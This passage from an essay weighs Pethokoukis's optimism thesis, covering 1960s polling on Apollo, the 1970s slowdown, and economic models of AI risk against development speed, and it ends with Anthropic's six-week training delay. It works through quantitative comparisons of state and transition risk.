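Pethokoukis also sees the retreat from research spending as an obvious mistake, which he blames on victory in the space race. Klein objected that the Cold War had driven the spending, and the Soviet Union was still strong in the 1970s. He also doubted that more money would achieve as much as Pethokoukis hopes, because SpaceX has advanced rocketry quickly on less money than NASA had. Pethokoukis answered that SpaceX had built on NASA's work, and that the government should examine how it awards grants as well as how much it spends. He said he was confident, "at least on even days", that extra funding would produce results, but that nobody would know until America tried it.

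Research usually takes years to affect what workers produce, so cuts in the late 1960s are unlikely to have caused a sudden break in 1973. They could more easily have helped prolong the slump, which is what Pethokoukis most wants to explain.

The Dispatch's reviewer thinks Pethokoukis misreads the postwar boom. America made about 60% of the world's manufactured goods in 1950 because the war had built up its industry and left its competitors in ruins. That explains America's share of the market better than it explains its productivity growth. Workers can produce more per hour whether or not foreign factories are in ruins, and the countries with the ruined factories grew faster. The reviewer makes a better point in noting that federal money helped pay for the internet, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket and the rapid development of Covid vaccines, which supports Pethokoukis's case for research spending.

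### Were Americans really so optimistic in the 1960s?

The public never much liked paying for Apollo, the great symbol of the old optimism. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) compared the common belief that Americans were enthusiastic with what they told pollsters. *The Myth of America's Love Affair with the Moon* reports that Launius, a historian at the Smithsonian's air and space museum, found that support for continuing to send people to the Moon rose above half only once during the programme, in October 1965. A majority thought Apollo was worth the expense only at the time of the first landing in 1969.

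In 1964 only 26% of Americans told Gallup that the country should "go all out" to beat the Russians to the Moon. In a 1967 Harris poll reported by HuffPost, 54% said the space programme wasn't worth $4 billion and a third said it was. In April 1970, after two successful landings, 56% told Harris that going to the Moon had not been worth the money and 39% said it had, according to The New Atlantis. The share who thought Apollo worth the cost later rose to 47% in 1979 and 77% in 1989, Scientific American reports.

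These answers show that people disliked the cost, not that they were Down Wing. In a 1965 Harris poll that HuffPost also cites, 57% said they would rather spend the money on removing salt from seawater, which was also an ambitious technology and more useful to most people. Many Americans may have expected a wonderful future but thought going to the Moon was a poor way to achieve it.

The polls count more heavily against the idea that popular optimism produced the policies. Washington paid for Apollo mainly to beat the Soviets, through most of a decade in which most voters doubted it was worth the price. Evidently, a government competing with a rival could fund such a program without an Up Wing public.

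Pethokoukis seems aware that a national mood is hard to measure. In *Is a future-optimist Vibe Shift happening?*, Pethokoukis (2024) called the evidence for a new wave of optimism "more impressionistic than empirical". That also describes most of his evidence about the 1960s, which comes from television, think tanks and conferences of executives.

### Did the gloom come before the slow growth?

Slow growth could have caused the pessimism. People whose wages stop rising have good reason to expect less from the future, and the 1970s also brought high inflation and queues for petrol.

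The experts' moods fit this explanation. The American Conservative notes that the book itself describes how gloomy leading economists were around the end of the Second World War. Paul Samuelson predicted record unemployment, and Alvin Hansen thought America had entered an age of permanent stagnation, but a boom followed. They had just lived through the Depression and, like the cheerful forecasters of the 1960s, mostly expected more of what they had recently seen. Neither group's mood seems to have had much influence on what came next.

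But discontent about the environment clearly came before the slowdown. *Silent Spring* appeared in 1962. In a 1964 speech that Klein played for Pethokoukis, President Johnson warned that pollution threatened the water, the food and the air, and that the country had to "prevent an ugly America". By January 1970, Nixon was talking about a "debt to nature". The economy was still booming through most of those years, so slow growth can't explain these complaints. Slow growth better explains the loss of faith in growth itself, which came later.

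Klein thinks people turned against growth because they disliked what it had produced. They saw smog, crowded parks and hillsides covered with identical houses, and San Francisco newspapers compared newcomers to locusts. Klein sees the same feeling today in city residents who like their brownstones and don't want apartment towers in their place. Pethokoukis is unconvinced and suspects that a very large generation was rebelling against its parents, who had probably thought those identical houses were better than the ones they grew up in.

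Klein's account fits the dates better. It also helps explain the international pattern, since other rich countries had built quickly after the war and many of their citizens disliked the results. It suggests a different remedy from that of Pethokoukis, who wants films and World's Fairs that make the future look attractive. The Dispatch's reviewer doubts that such images change attitudes and suspects they may only follow them. Someone who opposed a new motorway in 1968 because the last one had flattened the neighbourhood had based their picture of the future on that experience.

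## Does the 1970s precedent justify faster AI development?

Pethokoukis fears that America will treat AI the way it treated nuclear power. His 2024 essay *The negative feedback loop that could ‘doom’ AI* describes an "idea trap" that America fell into in the 1970s. Pessimistic stories led to bad policy, which slowed growth, which made the pessimism more convincing. Mistakes made in such a trap tend to last, and his main example is again the environmental review law of 1970.

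He contrasts this with the internet, which Washington mostly left alone in the 1990s. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose argument he endorses, doubts that Washington will do the same with AI. The public has watched decades of films about murderous machines, AI arrived when many people were already angry at technology companies, and both parties will accuse it of political bias. Big AI firms may also welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Goldman expects those rules to leave a few giants, whose power will then prompt more rules.

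Pethokoukis had argued that regulation would deprive America of the benefits of AI. By January 2025 he had gone further, arguing in Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* that faster development would also protect people from AI's dangers, and that slowing down "may be the biggest risk of all".

Pethokoukis applied this view to the news in his 2026 columns. That spring, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed Vice President Vance, who summoned the heads of the AI companies to discuss how small-town banks, hospitals and water utilities could defend themselves. The administration began to consider formal oversight. In *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (2026), Pethokoukis responded "Yikes" to the idea of approving new models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. As the title suggests, he would rather grade AI than license it. In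 *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026), he attributed calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to an aversion to the risk and disruption of market capitalism.

In *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out* (2026), he also describes what he sees as a precedent for today's fears about jobs. The precedent fits poorly with the rest of his theory, because the 1960s are his model Up Wing decade. If Americans could panic about automation during the post-war boom, fear of technology doesn't reliably lead to slow growth.

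Pethokoukis does not dismiss catastrophic risk. In *The economics of AI apocalypse* (2025), he says that more spending on safety research makes sense and that a federally funded "moonshot" on AI safety might too. He also says the country should proceed carefully and adjust as it learns. He opposes a general slowdown much more firmly than targeted rules.

### Why speed could reduce risk

For the claim about safety, Pethokoukis relies on *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. They ask whether faster technological progress raises or lowers the chance, over the whole future, of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss.

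Their simplest model contains only state risk, the danger that accumulates with the time spent at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals are an example, since each year with them carries some chance of war. Suppose technology at level A has a yearly hazard of δ(A) and advances at speed v. The world then spends 1/v years at each level, so cumulative risk is the sum of δ(A)/v over all the levels it passes through. Doubling the speed halves this risk. The chance of survival is e raised to minus the cumulative risk, so a cumulative risk of 0.2 means an 82% chance of surviving.

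If the hazard never falls toward zero, its total over time can be infinite, and then a catastrophe is certain sooner or later. Going faster can't make it any more likely. But stopping altogether makes a catastrophe certain even where further progress would have led to safety, because the world stays forever at a level of technology that carries some danger.

Their second mechanism is wealth. A poor society accepts dangerous technology because it badly needs the income. As it gets richer, it gains less from each extra dollar and has more to lose, so it will give up more income for safety. Existential risk may therefore rise and later fall, as pollution often does when countries develop, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

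In the revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Speeding up makes people both richer and safer until growth reaches that rate, after which going faster makes them richer but less safe.

### Ten steps in five years or twenty

Pethokoukis illustrates the first mechanism with an AI project of ten steps. He says that completing them in five years rather than twenty means less time exposed to danger. He gives no probabilities, but if the state risk were 1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe would be 4.9% over five years and 18.2% over twenty.

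Moving to a new technology may also carry a transition risk, which comes from the steps themselves, however long they take. Switching on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict is one example. If each step carries a 1% risk, the combined risk of ten steps is 9.6% at any speed. If going faster doubles the risk of each step, perhaps because there is less time for testing, the combined risk rises to 18.3%.

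| Assumptions | Ten steps in 5 years | Ten steps in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| State risk only, 1% a year | 4.9% | 18.2% |
| Transition risk only, 1% a step | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Transition risk only, doubled by haste | 18.3% | 9.6% |
| Both risks, haste makes no difference | 14.0% | 26.0% |
| Both risks, haste doubles transition risk | 22.3% | 26.0% |

When both risks are present, the fast route is safer unless haste raises the danger of each step from 1% to more than about 2.5%. That threshold depends heavily on the state risk, which is 1% a year here. If the state risk were 0.1% a year, the slow route would be safer once haste raised the danger of each step to about 1.15%.

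Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this. In a passage of the 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they write that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation". Running twice as many experiments a year would then more than double the yearly danger. The safest speed would be finite, but still above zero as long as there is any state risk. This is a good argument against stopping forever, but it doesn't show that AI companies are currently moving too slowly.

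### What if only AI speeds up?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their basic result covers only a "perfectly balanced acceleration", in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. It does not cover faster AI development while laws and safety research move at their old pace.

Their own counterexample shows how much this can matter. In it, the risk at any moment is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that shrinks on a fixed timetable as protective tools and policies improve. After t years, technology has reached (1+t)^k, where a higher k means faster progress, and the second factor has fallen to 1/(1+t)². If k is 0.5, cumulative risk over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%, but if k is 1.5, cumulative risk grows without limit and the chance of survival is zero.

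The optimistic result can still hold under good policy, because a society that gets richer faster can also tighten its precautions faster. In the model, those precautions are bans on risky processes or spending on protection. The environmental laws of the 1970s are a real case of a rich country deciding to pay for safety, yet Pethokoukis considers them an overcorrection. He also expects AI to outpace corporate governance and government regulation "almost inevitably". If so, AI may fall under the policy failures that Trammell and Aschenbrenner name as an exception to their result.

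In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies the same two kinds of risk to proposals for pacing AI. Gan agrees with Pethokoukis that slowing down adds months of state risk and does not by itself make the next step safer. But researchers can use the time to learn things that make every later model less dangerous.

In Gan's scenario, an AI company's computing power doubles every six months. A company that starts a year late can therefore repeat its original research path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. Gan calculates that a company could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8% by working only on safety at first and then following its original path with every milestone equally late, but its customers would lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The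 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is. If it is unproductive, a delay mostly adds state risk, and Pethokoukis is right to favour faster development.

### How much risk are the benefits worth?

Other economists ask whether the benefits of AI justify the danger at all. In a paper that Pethokoukis summarises fairly, Chad Jones of Stanford finds that people with ordinary attitudes to risk should be very cautious, since even infinite wealth might not be worth a chance of extinction. Jones makes an exception if AI could help people live longer, because that would directly offset the danger to their lives. In another paper Pethokoukis discusses, Jones estimates that governments should spend at least 1% of economic output a year on AI safety, and perhaps around 16%.

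Growiec and Prettner (2025) go further in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They ask whether a benevolent planner would build AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Unless the risk of extinction can be brought to zero, the planner would often prefer not to build it. By Pethokoukis's account, the acceptable risk is below one in a hundred thousand. In their model, with realistic risk aversion, each increase in income adds less to well-being than the last, and total well-being never passes a certain ceiling, whereas extinction destroys everything. The conclusion reverses only if well-being can grow without limit.

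Pethokoukis objects that these conclusions depend on assumptions nobody can prove, but the same is true of the model he prefers. He also borrows the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that AI is not alive and so has no goals of its own. But Growiec and Prettner's argument requires only a conflict between what the system is optimising and what people need, such as a conflict over energy, whether or not the AI is conscious or hostile.

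His best reply is that they neglect dangers the world already faces, including nuclear war and pandemics, which advanced AI might help to prevent. This is the state risk that makes speed attractive in the ten-step example. However, the estimates that Growiec and Prettner collect suggest it is small. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at about one in six, of which AI accounts for ten percentage points, leaving less than 0.1% a year for everything else. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the risk from everything else lower still, at about one percentage point by 2100.

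These are guesses, and they leave out the state risk from existing AI systems. But if they are roughly right, haste does more harm than good once it makes each step slightly more dangerous.

Pethokoukis points out that nobody seems likely to stop developing AI or to spend trillions on safety, so in practice such papers are useful for supporting some increase in safety research. That position is sensible, and much weaker than the claim that acceleration is the solution to AI risk.

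### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

The comparison between AI and nuclear power is popular well beyond Pethokoukis's newsletter. The Washington Examiner, for example, ran an opinion column titled *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition*. The comparison is partly right. Opponents of nuclear power exaggerated its dangers and paid too little attention to those of coal. Weak demand and tight money did much to stop reactor orders, but regulation made it harder to resume them.

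Pethokoukis's strongest lesson from the 1970s is about how long restrictions last. If AI could raise productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.5% a year, delaying it by one year would leave output per hour about 1% lower than it would otherwise have been, and blocking it for fifty years would leave it nearly 40% lower. The 1970s are therefore a good reason to distrust rules with no end date, but less of a reason to oppose a short delay with a definite purpose.

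The harms also differ in whether anyone can correct them. A reactor accident can ruin a region, but engineers elsewhere can study it and change their designs. Pethokoukis's general view is that rich countries don't need perfect foresight because they can "solve problems as they happen". That is good advice about AI systems that give bad medical advice or put people out of work, but it is little help if people permanently lose control of a superintelligent system, because they couldn't apply what they learned.

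The harms of building a technology and of delaying it fall on different people. People living near a reactor bore most of the risk of an accident, while the wider public breathed the smoke from coal plants that ran in place of reactors. Delaying AI would also hurt people who had no say in the decision, such as patients waiting for a treatment that AI could have found sooner. But an AI catastrophe would reach everyone, including people in countries that have no influence over the companies building AI. A company or government that chooses its own speed therefore has good reason to go faster than the rest of the world would want.

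The comparison with the 1970s usually omits nuclear weapons. In Slow Boring's *The Techno-Optimist’s Fallacy*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias points out that nobody can buy a tactical nuclear weapon at Walmart, and says he is glad that conservatives accept this limit on the right to bear arms. America probably restricted reactors too much, but it was right to restrict bombs. That history doesn't show whether a new AI model is more like a reactor or a bomb.

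### Can someone favour growth and fear superintelligence?

Yglesias only partly fits the Up Wing label. He thinks Western societies "took a bad turn in the 1970s" and is angry at the activists who crippled nuclear power. He also thinks technology has probably done more than anything else to improve human life, but he calls it a fallacy to infer that each new technology is good. He points out that advances in making fentanyl have been bad for San Francisco and that the invention of cigarettes was bad for nearly everybody. AI companies say they are trying to build something smarter than people, which he considers "self-evidently risky" regardless of how much good electric lighting and vaccines have done.

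*Technological progress isn't always good* (2026) argues that optimists have nearly always been right, but in disputes that took place within particular societies over the past 250 years. Ocean-going ships allowed outsiders to destroy the Inca, and farming allowed settled societies to kill or enslave hunter-gatherers living on good land. The industrial record is therefore weaker evidence about a technology that might shift power away from the people who now have it.

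A Slow Boring reader replied that optimists don't believe all progress is good, but they don't trust activists and officials to decide which progress to allow. This is a better argument than the one Yglesias attacks, and it is close to Pethokoukis's complaint about permission slips. But someone still has to decide, and for the most powerful models, a handful of companies currently do.

One can also favor speeding up some technologies and slowing others. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that if transformative AI is near, several years of "differential" development, in which protective technologies advance ahead of dangerous ones, could be quite valuable. Someone can consistently want faster vaccines, more reactors and slower superintelligence, and may agree with Pethokoukis about almost everything that was lost in the Great Downshift.

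Gregory Conti, a political theorist at Princeton, makes a more radical complaint in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* (2026). He argues that most critics of AI talk only about future dangers and overlook what it is already doing. Machines can now hold a conversation, which only people could do before. Conti believes widespread use of such machines will make Americans less free and less virtuous, and will degrade their culture. He wants to limit AI that imitates human personality and competes with authors and artists, and to end the pursuit of superintelligence.

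In *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI* (2026), Pethokoukis writes that he "couldn't disagree more" with Conti, and he notes that Conti's magazine, Compact, is a home for critics of liberalism. But the model Pethokoukis relies on compares the chances of catastrophe at different speeds of development, so it doesn't address Conti's objection to the kind of society AI would lead to even without a catastrophe. Some of Conti's claims are hard to test, and his remedy would restrict a great deal of harmless use. Still, the view that a society full of artificial companions is a worse one is a judgement about how to live, and the history of American productivity has little bearing on it.

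### Data centres and a six-week delay

The up-wing and down-wing labels settle little, as the votes of 3 November 2026 show. American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

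Pethokoukis had anticipated this kind of opposition. In *AI frontier models as America's new frontier* (2026), he separates ordinary people, who think a data centre uses too much power, land and water, from "Down Wing through and through" activists, who he says use those complaints to attack AI itself. By his account, then, most of these voters were not expressing a view about the future of technology. Their votes still resemble the 1970s more closely than any AI safety rule does, because local people are blocking construction over its side effects. His history is most useful in these local disputes, and developers have an obvious way to address them, which is to pay for the power and water themselves and clean up the air.

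Anthropic's decision is harder to classify. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The delay is meant to give it time to improve security and alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic is hardly Down Wing, since it builds some of the world's most powerful AI, but it is doing what Pethokoukis warns against.

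The ten-step example gives a better way to judge the delay. Six more weeks add about 0.12 percentage points of risk if the state risk is 1% a year, and about 0.01 points if it is 0.1%. The delay improves safety overall if the extra work reduces the risk from the next model by more than that, which seems achievable in six weeks. Six weeks is also short compared with the leading country's lead over its closest rival, which the AI Futures Project puts at four to eight months, according to Gan. The same forecasters estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the pause in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.
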